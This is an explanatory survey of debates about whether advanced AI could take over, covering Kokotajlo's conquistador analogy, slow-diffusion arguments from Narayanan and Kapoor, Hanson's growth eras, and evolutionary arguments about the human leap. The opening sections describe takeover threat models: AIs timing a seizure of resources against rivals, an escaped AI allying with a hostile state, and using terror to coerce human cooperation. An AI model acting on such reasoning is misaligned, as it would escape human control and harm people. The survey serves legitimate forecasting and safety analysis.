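People would also have more warning than chimpanzees did. The Aztecs could watch Cortés gather allies, and he and a few hundred men lived in the middle of their capital for months. According to Kokotajlo, the Aztecs thought their emperor would be safe as long as they cooperated. If the analogy holds, people could see a takeover coming and still fail to stop it because they misjudge what the other side is willing to do.

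Competition among AIs could lead them to attempt a takeover sooner. A 2024 extension of the analogy describes several groups of AIs that could each seize some easily available resources. A group that waits will grow stronger and have a better chance in an open conflict, but another group might act first. Suppose that an AI has a 30 percent chance of success now and would have a 60 percent chance next year, but loses everything if a rival acts before then. It does better to act now if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to act within the year. Human allies might also lead a group to act sooner, since they would add to its strength.

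An AI that acts early is more likely to fail, which would give its opponents a chance to respond. But it might also treat people worse than a much stronger AI would. Cortés used terror to intimidate his enemies and win over hesitant groups. An AI that depended on human cooperation might have reason to do the same, whereas one that could easily overpower everyone would not need to.

### Kokotajlo's views in 2025 and 2026

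Kokotajlo has continued to use the analogy. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a podcast interview from April 2025, Patel asked him and the blogger Scott Alexander why a million copies of an AI would unite against humanity. Kokotajlo answered that the copies would be much more alike than any group of people. He also said that the history of the conquistadors had heavily influenced him, and that the AIs might not need to be united. One of the most important battles in the conquest of Peru was between two Spanish forces in front of Cuzco. European countries fought one another throughout the colonial period and still took over much of the world.

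The same month, Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and several colleagues published AI 2027, a fictional month-by-month account of how AI might develop. In the August 2027 section, US intelligence agencies worry that an AI could escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to Cortés, who escaped from Tenochtitlán, allied with Tlaxcala and other rival cities, and destroyed the capital with mostly native armies. A hostile state already has an army, so an AI that allied with one would not have to build a coalition through a series of small victories.

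By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, according to an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He thought that, under current conditions, AIs were more likely than not to turn on people. He also worried that a president or a few chief executives could use AI to take control. He argued that a president could hardly become a dictator by threatening to use nuclear weapons at home, but that superintelligent AI would be extremely effective in domestic political struggles.

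He wants the United States and China to agree to slow AI development, make AI research public and let other companies and countries catch up. If the conquest analogy is right, this would reduce the danger by narrowing any one party's advantage. But catching up would not be enough, because Cortés and Pizarro also relied on divisions among their opponents. The countries in such an agreement would have to avoid helping a dangerous newcomer against an old rival, as Tlaxcala did when it joined Cortés against the Aztecs.

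## The case from past technologies and economic revolutions

Most technologies change a society only as its people learn to use them, and supporters of the technology analogy expect the same of AI. Cortés, by contrast, could use steel and horses against the Aztecs without waiting for anyone in Mexico to adopt them. Supporters disagree about which past changes AI resembles, so their forecasts differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, computers and the internet. These are general-purpose technologies, meaning that people use and improve them across most of the economy, and each took decades to have its full effect. Hanson compares AI with the arrival of farming and of industry, and expects the world economy to eventually double every few weeks. Neither forecast includes a sudden takeover by one AI or one company.

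### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to a changed economy into four stages. Invention is the development of the method, and innovation turns methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and it may require firms, laws and social norms to change. In the programming example from Narayanan's slides, a large language model is an invention, a code editor built on it is an innovation, and people who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Diffusion would mean something like software tailored to each person.

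Each stage has its own delays, so speeding up an early stage does not remove the later ones. Invention is slowed partly because researchers herd around the same ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, then spent most of the past decade on one design, the transformer. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers.

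Innovation is slow because a system that can do a task may not do it reliably. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. That took more than two decades because developers could not risk crashes, whereas AlphaZero's losses during training were harmless. Firms also rely on a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down, so an AI may have to learn on the job in each industry or even each firm.

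Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 ways institutions use statistical predictions, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, to make decisions about people. Most still relied on simple methods that were decades old.

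Diffusion can stall for reasons that have little to do with the technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment even though everyone can see the drawbacks. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not bottlenecks, because earlier software had already made those parts quick.

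### How factories took up electricity

The main historical example of slow diffusion is the electrification of American factories. Narayanan and Kapoor take it from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), in which Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, wanted to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the 1980s. He argued that electricity had once been just as disappointing. Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Both figures took roughly another two decades to reach 50 percent. If motors spread along a symmetrical S-shaped curve, they would have needed about forty years to go from 5 to 95 percent.

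A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long overhead shafts. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines. According to a retelling by History News Network, owners therefore built factories on several floors around the engine, with all the belts running at the same speed. The machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, even if workers then had to carry materials back and forth between steps.

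When electric motors arrived, owners tried to fit them into their existing factories. Often, according to Newport's *On the Dynamo and Email*, they just replaced the steam engine with a large motor. They kept the shafts, belts and crowded floors, so the factory saved some energy but made its goods in the same way as before. Later, some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Few had reason to go further while their old buildings and equipment still worked.

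The larger gains came from putting a small motor on every machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traced this change from 1880 to 1930 and concluded that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same labor and capital. Without shafts, a factory could be a single-story building with its machines arranged in the order of the work, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the rest. Owners had to learn how to run these factories, mostly by trial and error. Workers had more autonomy, so hiring and training changed too.

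Productivity in American manufacturing accelerated sharply only after the First World War, nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the acceleration to the new kind of factory, which saved on buildings and equipment while raising output per worker.

*Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares North Carolina factories that used electricity between 1905 and 1926 with factories that used other power. Because more productive factories may have electrified sooner, the study follows the same textile factories over time. It finds large gains from electrification, and emphasizes finance and infrastructure in explaining why so many owners nevertheless did without it.

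If that is right, part of the forty-year delay occurred because owners could not borrow money or connect to a power line, rather than because they had yet to learn what motors were good for. These obstacles are smaller for AI, which runs on computers and networks that most firms already have. Anthropic (2025) gives this as one reason why AI reached a level of adoption in two years that took the internet about five. But the North Carolina figures cover years when the new factory designs were also spreading, so some of the gains may have come from redesign.

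### Why decades, and why no sudden takeover

Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast of change over decades would hold even if researchers could improve AI methods arbitrarily fast. Developers would still have to find out from users where their products fail, and users would still have to change how they work before developers could learn much from them. Electricity, computers and the internet each went through this loop over several decades. Even if AI went through it faster, the change might still be slow compared with a takeover. AI's early use outpaced the internet's by a factor of two and a half. If AI outpaced factory motors by the same factor, going from 5 to 95 percent adoption would take 16 years.

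They also doubt that AI will automate most of the economy all at once. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. An AI able to do every job that exists today could therefore arrive after people had already begun to do other jobs.

A sudden takeover is implausible on this view because AI's benefits and dangers both come mainly from systems in use. An AI that has just become much more capable in a laboratory doesn't run any hospitals, banks or armies. Many people would first have to decide to let it, and any of them could hesitate or set conditions. (Whether people could keep control of the AI afterward is a separate question.) Narayanan and Kapoor also expect power to stay divided among countries. They think no country is likely to keep a long lead in inventing AI, although countries may differ greatly in how well they use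 it.

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who think AI is already spreading at record speed are confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that does not mean they use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day.

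Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI feels faster than earlier technologies, and they no longer attribute this to a mental bias. In the 1990s, people who wanted the internet had to save up for a computer and put up with a slow connection, and they learned how to use it in the meantime. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to adopt them.

When the AI 2027 team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like 2025. They also wrote that nobody should become more sympathetic to their view because a new model disappoints, or less sympathetic because of a breakthrough. This is consistent, since their forecast is about how AI is used, but it means that news about AI's abilities can hardly count as evidence against them. The one exception they named is that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns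 to improve itself, although they expect the obstacles outside the laboratory to remain even then.

By May 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and several colleagues accepted that teams of AI agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help, but they did not change their economic forecast. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published the same month, Kapoor and Narayanan explained that their argument about speed applies to jobs and economic growth but not to deliberate misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They think strong defenses can limit the harm from attacks, and that trying to keep the most advanced AI from hostile states would not work for long because those states can match it within months.

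Slow diffusion is a reason to expect that people will not quickly hand AI the job of running the economy. But it does not protect against an AI, or a small group using AI, that takes control by force or deceit. Cortés, for example, took Tenochtitlán long before European technology had spread through Mexico.

Another weakness of the comparison with electricity is that a capable enough AI might redesign the factory around it, which an electric motor could not do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents both sides of the dispute over how quickly AI would spread. People who expect rapid diffusion argue that a highly capable AI might adapt itself to each organization and solve the problems that hold up its own adoption. Their opponents reply that regulators, liability rules and missing infrastructure would cause delays however capable the AI was. For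 example, an AI could not grant itself a license to practice medicine. But the company that builds the AI needs no license to use it for its own research, and has to change only how its own organization works. An AI could therefore become much more capable while most of the economy was still learning to use earlier versions.

### Innovation in many small steps

Hanson also thinks technologies improve through use, and he gave his reasons in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum a few months before his debate with Yudkowsky. A tractor has thousands of parts, and each may depend on dozens of technologies, so even a spectacular improvement to one part makes the tractor only a little better. Computers had been doubling in power for their price every couple of years, but people who used them to write letters hardly noticed. Hanson says most of the small gains come from the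 people who build and use the technologies rather than from research laboratories.

If large systems improve smoothly because they have many parts, the world economy should improve most smoothly, since it has the most parts. Hanson found this in the figures of the economic historian Angus Maddison, in which world output grew at a fairly steady rate from 1950 to 2003, with no visible jump from computers or anything else. He argued that even radical nanotechnology would do little more than cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was less than 10 percent of the American economy. If that whole tenth became free, the resources it had used could raise output by about 11 percent, which is less than four years of growth at 3 percent.

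Hanson doubts that one project could outgrow everyone else, because it would have to make by itself the improvements that normally come from millions of people in different industries. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) observed that at any time some activities are growing much faster than the economy as a whole, but that they almost always slow down once the size of the rest of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one of them transforms the whole economy and raises its growth rate.

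### Three eras and the arithmetic of a fourth

Hanson thinks the growth rate has jumped at least twice. For about two million years, humans and their ancestors lived by foraging, and their numbers rose from about 10,000 to 4 million, doubling about every quarter of a million years. After people began to farm, their numbers and output doubled about every 900 years. Industry then brought the doubling time down to about 15 years. Fire, writing and computers were important, but in Hanson's view none changed the growth rate in this way. He would therefore put electricity, Narayanan and Kapoor's main example, in a different reference class from farming.

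The figures in Hanson's 2000 paper differ somewhat from those in his 2008 article, especially for industry. The last row of the table shows the doubling time for industry divided by each earlier speed-up.

| Era | Doubling time, 2008 article | Doubling time, 2000 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | About 900 years | 909 years |
| Industry | About 15 years | 6.3 years |
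| Next era, if the pattern holds | 22 to 91 days | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

In the 2008 figures, the farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the foraging economy, and the industrial economy about 60 times as fast as the farming economy. Similar speedups would cut a 15-year doubling time to between 22 and 91 days. IEEE Spectrum nevertheless printed Hanson's range as "a week to a month", which better fits the 9 to 38 days calculated from the 6.3-year figure. Hanson argued in the 2000 paper that the shift to industry was only about half complete, and that output would double every 6.3 years once it was finished. Starting from today's doubling time of about 25 years, the next era's would be between five weeks and five months.

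Hanson suggests the cause would be machines that can do most human mental work. Two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so cheaper labor would affect the whole economy at once. He pictures human tasks as land and machine tasks as a rising sea. The sea has so far covered only a little land at a time, so machines have displaced relatively few workers and mostly raised the incomes of others. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers but raised that of machinists and car designers. But if many tasks lie at about the same height, a small further rise would let machines take over all of them.

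Growth would then speed up because factories can make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. The price of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so each new machine worker would cost less than the last. Computers would also improve faster as more people used and studied them. None of this requires machines to become more intelligent than people or to design their own successors.

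This is also where Hanson disagrees most with Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of adoption is limited by how quickly people can learn, reorganize and make laws. Hanson expects fast machine minds to take over positions of authority and push aside slow human committees and regulators. If he is right, we can learn little from the slow adoption of electricity about an economy in which machines, rather than people, adopt new technology.

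### Very fast growth without a conqueror

The past transitions took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. Output had been doubling every 250,000 years before the shift to farming, which took a few thousand years, and every 900 years before the shift to industry, which took a few centuries. If the next transition follows this pattern, it would take less than 15 years. Hanson worked out a version as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. Within three years of the first noticeable change, the economy would be doubling annually, and within two more years it might grow a million-fold, doubling about every five weeks on average.

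People might not recognize the start of such a transition. In another example, from Hanson's 2000 paper, the growth rate rises by 6 percent of its previous value in the first year of noticeable change. If output had been doubling every 15 years, growth would rise from 4.7 to 5.0 percent, which could look like an ordinary good year. Six years later, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

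Hanson still expects no takeover, because the earlier transitions spread across large populations. Many farming communities grew at once, and industry spread from country to country as people copied one another. He thinks machine workers would also spread quickly, since the first might cost billions of dollars to make but the millionth only thousands. He doesn't expect a war between humans and robots either, because wars mostly break out between separate nations and ethnic groups, and the robots would live and trade among people.

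Hanson's future would still be very unequal. If machines could do every task, wages would fall too low for most people to live on. The wealth of people who owned land or businesses that supply machines would grow about as fast as the economy. He thought a small share of that wealth would be enough to keep everyone else comfortable, though someone would have to give it to them. He expected the machines to be copies of scanned human brains, and trillions of them might come from the same few people. A few owners or a few widely copied minds could therefore end up with most of the power, even without conquest.

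Hanson's case against takeover also depends on whether other countries could keep up. When output doubles every 15 years, an economy six months behind another on the same path is only about 2 percent smaller. If output doubles every 91 days, the lagging economy is a quarter of the leader's size, and if output doubles every 22 days, it is about one three-hundredth. Trade and imitation would have to be extremely fast to prevent such gaps. But Hanson expects rapid growth to discourage long-distance transport and encourage local production, which would make it harder for distant countries to share in the growth.

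The earlier transitions also did not benefit everyone. Hanson modeled each transition by combining the outputs of the old and new eras, x and y, with the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). A high value of a means that the new way of life mostly replaced the old one, while a low value means that the two supported each other. He estimated a at 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. Farmers took land and labor that foragers needed, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better tools. A transition to machines that can replace workers might be more like the one to farming. People who did not take up farming were mostly displaced, even though no single group of farmers took over the world.

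### Growth eras or one accelerating curve

Hanson's series has three economic eras and so only two transitions, which is very little evidence for predicting another. In the 2000 paper he added an earlier era, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, though he acknowledged that brain size is not a measure of economic output. In the abstract of a December 2000 version, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

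The forecast also depends heavily on how one counts the transitions. Hanson tried a second model that adds up four growth processes. It fits the past almost as well as his preferred model, with an average error of 1.8 percent rather than 1.7, but it splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller steps. If the next speed-up resembled one of those steps, the economy would double every one to four years instead of every few weeks.

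Predicting when the next era will begin is harder still. If the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996 by Hanson's preferred model. If it lasts for as many doublings as the era of brain growth, it will end in about 2072. Hanson also tested what his models would have predicted in 1900. The four-process model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, while his preferred model predicted only 22-fold. Output grew 37-fold.

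A different objection is that there may be no distinct eras. Growth may have been accelerating all along, because a larger economy has more people to think of improvements. An analysis from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes world output as doubling faster, on average, as the economy grew. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output Y, so dY/dt = cY². The solution is Y = 1/(c(T − t)), where T is the date at which output becomes infinite. Output doubles each time the time remaining until T halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

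For a long time, each doubling of world output tended to take less time than the one before. *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doublings since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and the next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. If the trend had continued, the doubling after 1975 would have taken seven or eight years, but it took 20, and the one after that took longer.

Hanson tested a curve of this kind and found an average error of 10 percent, far worse than either of his own models. The best-fitting version of the curve reached infinity in 2004. In an earlier and better-known curve, published in 1960 by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, the human population becomes infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Later versions allow for the recent slowdown. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* concludes that the long-run trend supports the possibility of radically faster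 growth, but that growth over the last half-century has fallen well behind that trend.

The older figures may be too poor to settle the question. They are largely population estimates, which economists convert into output by assuming how much each person produced. If the estimate for the year 0 were wrong by a factor of two, the single doubling they show over the next thousand years could have been two doublings or none. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one researcher who had modeled this history wrote that, because the data are so bad, advanced mathematics may be no more informative than an ordinary argument.

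Whether growth came in distinct eras or followed a single curve affects how much warning to expect. If there are eras, growth could look normal until a new kind of economy suddenly took over. If there is one curve, population is a likely explanation for the recent slowdown. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, but over the last century or two wealth has grown faster than population. Machines that do the work of people could restore the old loop, because a richer economy could again add more workers. Growth would then speed up more gradually than if a new era began, though it could still become far faster than any growth seen in the history of electricity.

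Neither reading can show who would hold power afterwards, because both use figures for the whole world. World output would look the same whether one firm or a thousand firms produced it.

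## What caused the human leap, and whether AI could repeat it

The evolution analogy depends on why humans came to dominate other species, which figures for world output cannot explain. If humans pulled ahead because their brains crossed some threshold of general intelligence, an AI might cross it too, but if the cause was a peculiarity of natural selection, AI developers may never see a similar leap.

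### A change of target

Christiano argued in 2018 that natural selection did not favor technology, science or culture until late in human evolution. The abilities that later made humans powerful have little to do with how many offspring a chimpanzee leaves. For millions of years, natural selection may therefore have passed over simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture.

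He gave two reasons why it might have done so. Natural selection works one generation at a time, so it cannot prepare a species for skills that will matter much later. It also acts mostly on individuals, and someone who passes on knowledge gains far less than the group does. Once culture became advantageous, selection for it started, and humans improved quickly.

AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily, as qualities that people deliberately pursue usually do. A quality that people ignore can change abruptly. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, compared this to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra after years of physics and learns it very fast. Measuring only the student's algebra would show a sudden jump, although the student had been learning steadily all along.

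Yudkowsky disputed this argument in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), saying that chimpanzees are of little use because their intelligence isn't general. Natural selection never favored skill in physics, chemistry or metallurgy in humans either. It favored chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, yet the resulting brains could also master the sciences needed to build a nuclear plant. Since only a modest number of genes can have changed, he argued, a small alteration must have brought many abilities at once. He concluded that in some parts of the space of possible minds, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

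Yudkowsky granted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim at generality. But he called the rest of Christiano's case an argument from ignorance, because people can know that conditions have changed without knowing what the new curve of progress looks like.

Both men accept that a small change to an ape-like brain can have enormous effects. They disagree about whether AI developers will reach such a change through many profitable intermediate versions or all at once, as natural selection did.

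### Whether developers could miss something simple

Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, examined Christiano's argument in 2020 and named it the "changing selection pressures argument", according to the page of that name on Issa Rice's wiki. Ngo pointed out that the argument works only if human progress was abrupt because natural selection had neglected culture, and if AI developers will not neglect anything comparable. He gave the first claim a 50 percent chance of being true and the second 30 percent. If the two are independent, the argument has only a 15 percent chance of being right. When a reader pointed this out, Ngo answered that he might be arguing about the wrong considerations, so he had moved only slightly toward expecting a fast takeoff.

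Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. One is that culture may be nearly useless until an animal can copy accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the first mistake comes on about the tenth copy, on average. At 95 percent it comes on about the twentieth, and at 99 percent on about the hundredth. A steady improvement in copying could therefore cause a sudden increase in how much culture a species can retain. Ngo gave this explanation a 40 percent chance of being the main one.

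Ngo gave 45 percent to the possibility that natural selection missed an opportunity, which is the explanation Christiano needs. Language is useless to an animal with nobody to talk to, and listeners have to trust speakers not to deceive them. But Ngo noted that animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite similar obstacles, often starting among relatives. He gave the remaining 15 percent to the possibility that skills such as learning a language are complex and require other mental abilities first. In that case, AI might also acquire them suddenly once it had those other abilities.

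He was more doubtful that AI developers would always notice what they were missing. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early networks. Ngo also asked whether anyone who had never seen an animal learn from another would have guessed how much chimpanzees could gain from it. The longer an idea goes unnoticed, the more computing power will be available when someone finds it, so a late discovery might cause a larger jump than an early one.

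Developers also don't aim at usefulness as directly as Christiano's argument suggests. They choose a training task that they can measure, such as predicting text in the case of OpenAI's GPT-3, and hope that other abilities come with it. Christiano answers that unexpected abilities appear within a single training run, while the field as a whole keeps whichever methods turn out to be useful. That seems right about methods that researchers have tried, but a method that nobody has tried could still produce a jump.

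### Culture as a gain that comes only once

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that humans went through something similar to a "sharp left turn" only because of a bottleneck that AI developers don't have. A sharp left turn is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods for controlling it stop working.

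Most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. They pass on only their genes, which change very little in one generation. Humans also pass on what they learn by teaching their children.

Pope estimated that culture accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change, even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation. The estimate assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.26 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one per generation. On this view, human brains had improved smoothly for a long time, but this mattered little until people could pass on what they had learned.

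AI developers put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training millions of small models for a long time, deleting them all and then slightly changing the design. They do train each new model from scratch, but this wastes less than it seems to. If each model uses five times as much computing power as the one before, all its predecessors together used only a quarter as much as it does. Pope concluded that AI has no hidden reserve of learning to release, and that human evolution is no evidence about how suddenly AI will improve.

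Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, called this account of evolution somewhere between "speculative" and "wrong". Animals have many ways to pass on more than genes. Beavers leave dams to their young, and many animals imitate their parents. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of a monkey's brain are mirror neurons, which fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing. Kulveit found it suspicious that animals with so much capacity for imitation would have left such a large gain unused.

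Kulveit suggested that the decisive event was the start of cultural evolution. Once ideas spread to new brains faster than they died out, they could compete and improve much as genes do, and this second evolutionary process led to the use of fire, trade and symbolic language. He imagined a world in which repeating one exact string of 128 bits casts a spell that makes an animal fitter. Animals could have had enough room in their brains for the string for ages before any of them happened on it. If human culture began with a similar accident, another could happen in AI. He claimed only that nobody understands the origin of culture well enough to rule out such a beginning.

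The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that Pope's own exceptions undermine his conclusion. Pope had allowed that takeoff might still be fast if AIs did AI research or sought new data to learn from. Mowshowitz thought these closely resembled people working out how to teach other people and preparing lessons for their children. Pope had noticed the resemblance but expected a smaller jump, because neither change would suddenly release a kind of learning many thousands of times faster than anything before it. Mowshowitz replied that many fast copies of a human-level researcher might well speed up research by orders of magnitude.

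He also argued that the human leap must be some evidence for a similar leap in AI, because if civilization had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, people would surely have taken that as a reason to expect slow progress from AI. Pope replied that if culture made the human leap inevitable, it would have happened whether or not minds in general tend to leap, so it is not evidence that they do.

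The size of the effect depends on how likely culture alone was to produce the human leap. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance to a general tendency that would have made the leap certain. If culture alone would certainly have produced the leap, that estimate should stay at 20 percent. If culture alone had an 80 percent chance of producing it, the estimate should rise only to 24 percent, but if culture alone had a 10 percent chance, the estimate should rise to 71 percent. Pope's conclusion therefore depends on near-certainty about events in the Stone Age.

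### Power that lies between brains

The philosopher Magnus Vinding goes further than Pope and denies that the power belongs to individual brains. Early humans had roughly the same brains as people today, but no physics and hardly any technology. Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to what happened "between and around brains", as people exchanged ideas and stored them in books and tools. It describes language and cumulative technology as steps from zero to one, which no later improvement can repeat. An AI might have a far better theory of biology than humans do, for example, but it would be improving on a kind of knowledge that humans already have and chimpanzees lack entirely.

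Vinding also doubts that human abilities occupy only a narrow band on the way to superintelligence. In chess, beginners are rated about 300, the highest human rating ever is 2,882, and perfect play is estimated at around 3,600. The best human is therefore much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. Computers took more than four decades and about a million times more computing power to go from beating novices to beating the world champion. But chess favors his argument because it has an upper limit on performance. Nobody knows where that limit is for science or persuasion, or whether the best humans are near it.

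If Vinding is right, a single AI that becomes somewhat more intelligent than people would resemble a brilliant new colleague more than a new species. But an AI can draw on existing civilization from the start, because it learns from what humans have already written, and its owner can run many copies that work together. Vinding's argument is therefore strong against the claim that a single AI could outgrow the rest of the world just by thinking, but much weaker against the claim that a company with a million AI workers could do so.

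### Brains, toddlers and apes

Scientists who study human origins disagree along similar lines. Some think humans accumulate more complex culture mainly because evolution made individuals more intelligent (Stout and Hecht (2017) call these "individual cognition" accounts). Others think social learning or social life changed first.

Brain anatomy gives little support to the idea that humans have a special organ for intelligence. The human brain fits Herculano-Houzel's rule for primates. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a later paper from her group, reports that the ratio of neurons in the human cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is also as expected, and that some other primates have a higher ratio. This supports Yudkowsky's premise that humans dominated the planet without a new kind of brain. Pope and Vinding can also accept that premise, since their explanations don't require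 a new kind of brain.

The human neuron count is less certain than the usual figure of 86 billion suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, puts the plausible range at 61 to 99 billion, or 2.2 to 3.5 times the estimate for chimpanzees. More neurons also don't always bring more culture. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives an estimate of 33 billion neurons for gorillas, about 5 billion more than for chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees have the richest tool traditions of any non-human ape.

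In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues published the best-known test of what individuals can do. They gave the same tasks to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, according to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*. The children were two and a half years old, and the chimpanzees were about ten on average. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, children and chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks about the physical world, but children did far better on social tasks.

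If greater general intelligence set humans apart from the start, the children should have done better on both kinds of task, so the result favors Pope and Vinding. But the children were only toddlers. Human adults can solve physical problems that no chimpanzee can, and the study can't show how much of that ability comes from culture and how much from years of further brain development. The children had also spent their whole lives among humans, which may have helped them with social tasks set by human experimenters.

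The tests may also be too coarse. The full set has 16 tasks, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, and researchers have since given some or all of them to ten more primate species and to parrots. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as apes. Either the threefold difference in neurons between baboons and gorillas hardly matters for these skills, or the tasks don't detect its effect. If they don't, they could also miss a real difference between chimpanzees and small children.

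### When tools became too complex to reinvent

Pope's theory implies that human power should have grown quickly once knowledge began to build up. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to date that point by counting the steps needed to make stone tools from different periods. They compared these counts with those for tools made by apes, tools made in experiments by people with no stoneworking experience, and stones flaked at random. Any tool within the range of these comparison counts is simple enough for an individual to invent alone. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the ranges.

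| Tools | Steps |
|---|---|
| Made without cumulative culture | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | Within the range above |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

From a study of stone tools, Paige and Perreault concluded that hominids relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago at the latest. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a similar period, roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago, partly because people then began to fix stone blades to wooden handles, which is very hard to learn just by watching. Cumulative culture may have begun earlier. Alex Mesoudi, an anthropologist who did not take part in the stone tool study, told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures could be older and have left no trace (*Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000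 Years Ago*).

These dates support part of Pope's account. Hominids had been walking upright and making tools for millions of years before their tools became too complex to reinvent, so better brains evidently did not bring much technology by themselves. But the dates also raise a problem. If culture accumulates 100,000 times as fast as genetic change, it is strange that nearly 590,000 years passed between these tools and the first farms. Over that time, the number of steps needed to make the most complex stone tools rose from about 7 to 18. Something else must have sped culture up later, such as language, larger populations or writing.

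Scientific American reports that Neanderthal tools took 9 to 13 steps to make, and that some were more complex than those of modern humans living at the same time. Neanderthals therefore had both large brains and cumulative culture, yet they never came to dominate other species as modern humans did, so cumulative culture was not enough. The difference could be Yudkowsky's missing component or Vinding's networks, since Neanderthals may have lacked either.

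### When natural selection began to favor culture

Christiano's argument depends on the claim that, for a long time, culture did not affect natural selection. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key 2026), a review, suggests that culture began to affect it very early. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, but Alastair Key, an archaeologist at Cambridge, estimates from the pattern of known sites that hominids first made such tools about 3.9 million years ago. Hominids whose hands were better at gripping sharp flakes would have got more food by using them, and their descendants would have relied on tools even more. In experiments, people with stronger grips and longer fingers use flakes more efficiently.

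Brains may have changed in the same way. *Homo erectus* had a larger brain and a smaller gut than earlier hominids. One explanation is that better ways of getting food supplied the energy for a bigger brain, which then made it possible to find even better ways. In another study that Key reviews, connections between parts of people's brains changed as they learned to make Stone Age tools, and those with stronger connections beneath one region tended to make better tools. Key thinks that even 2 million years is "far too brief a timeframe" for the joint evolution of genes and culture.

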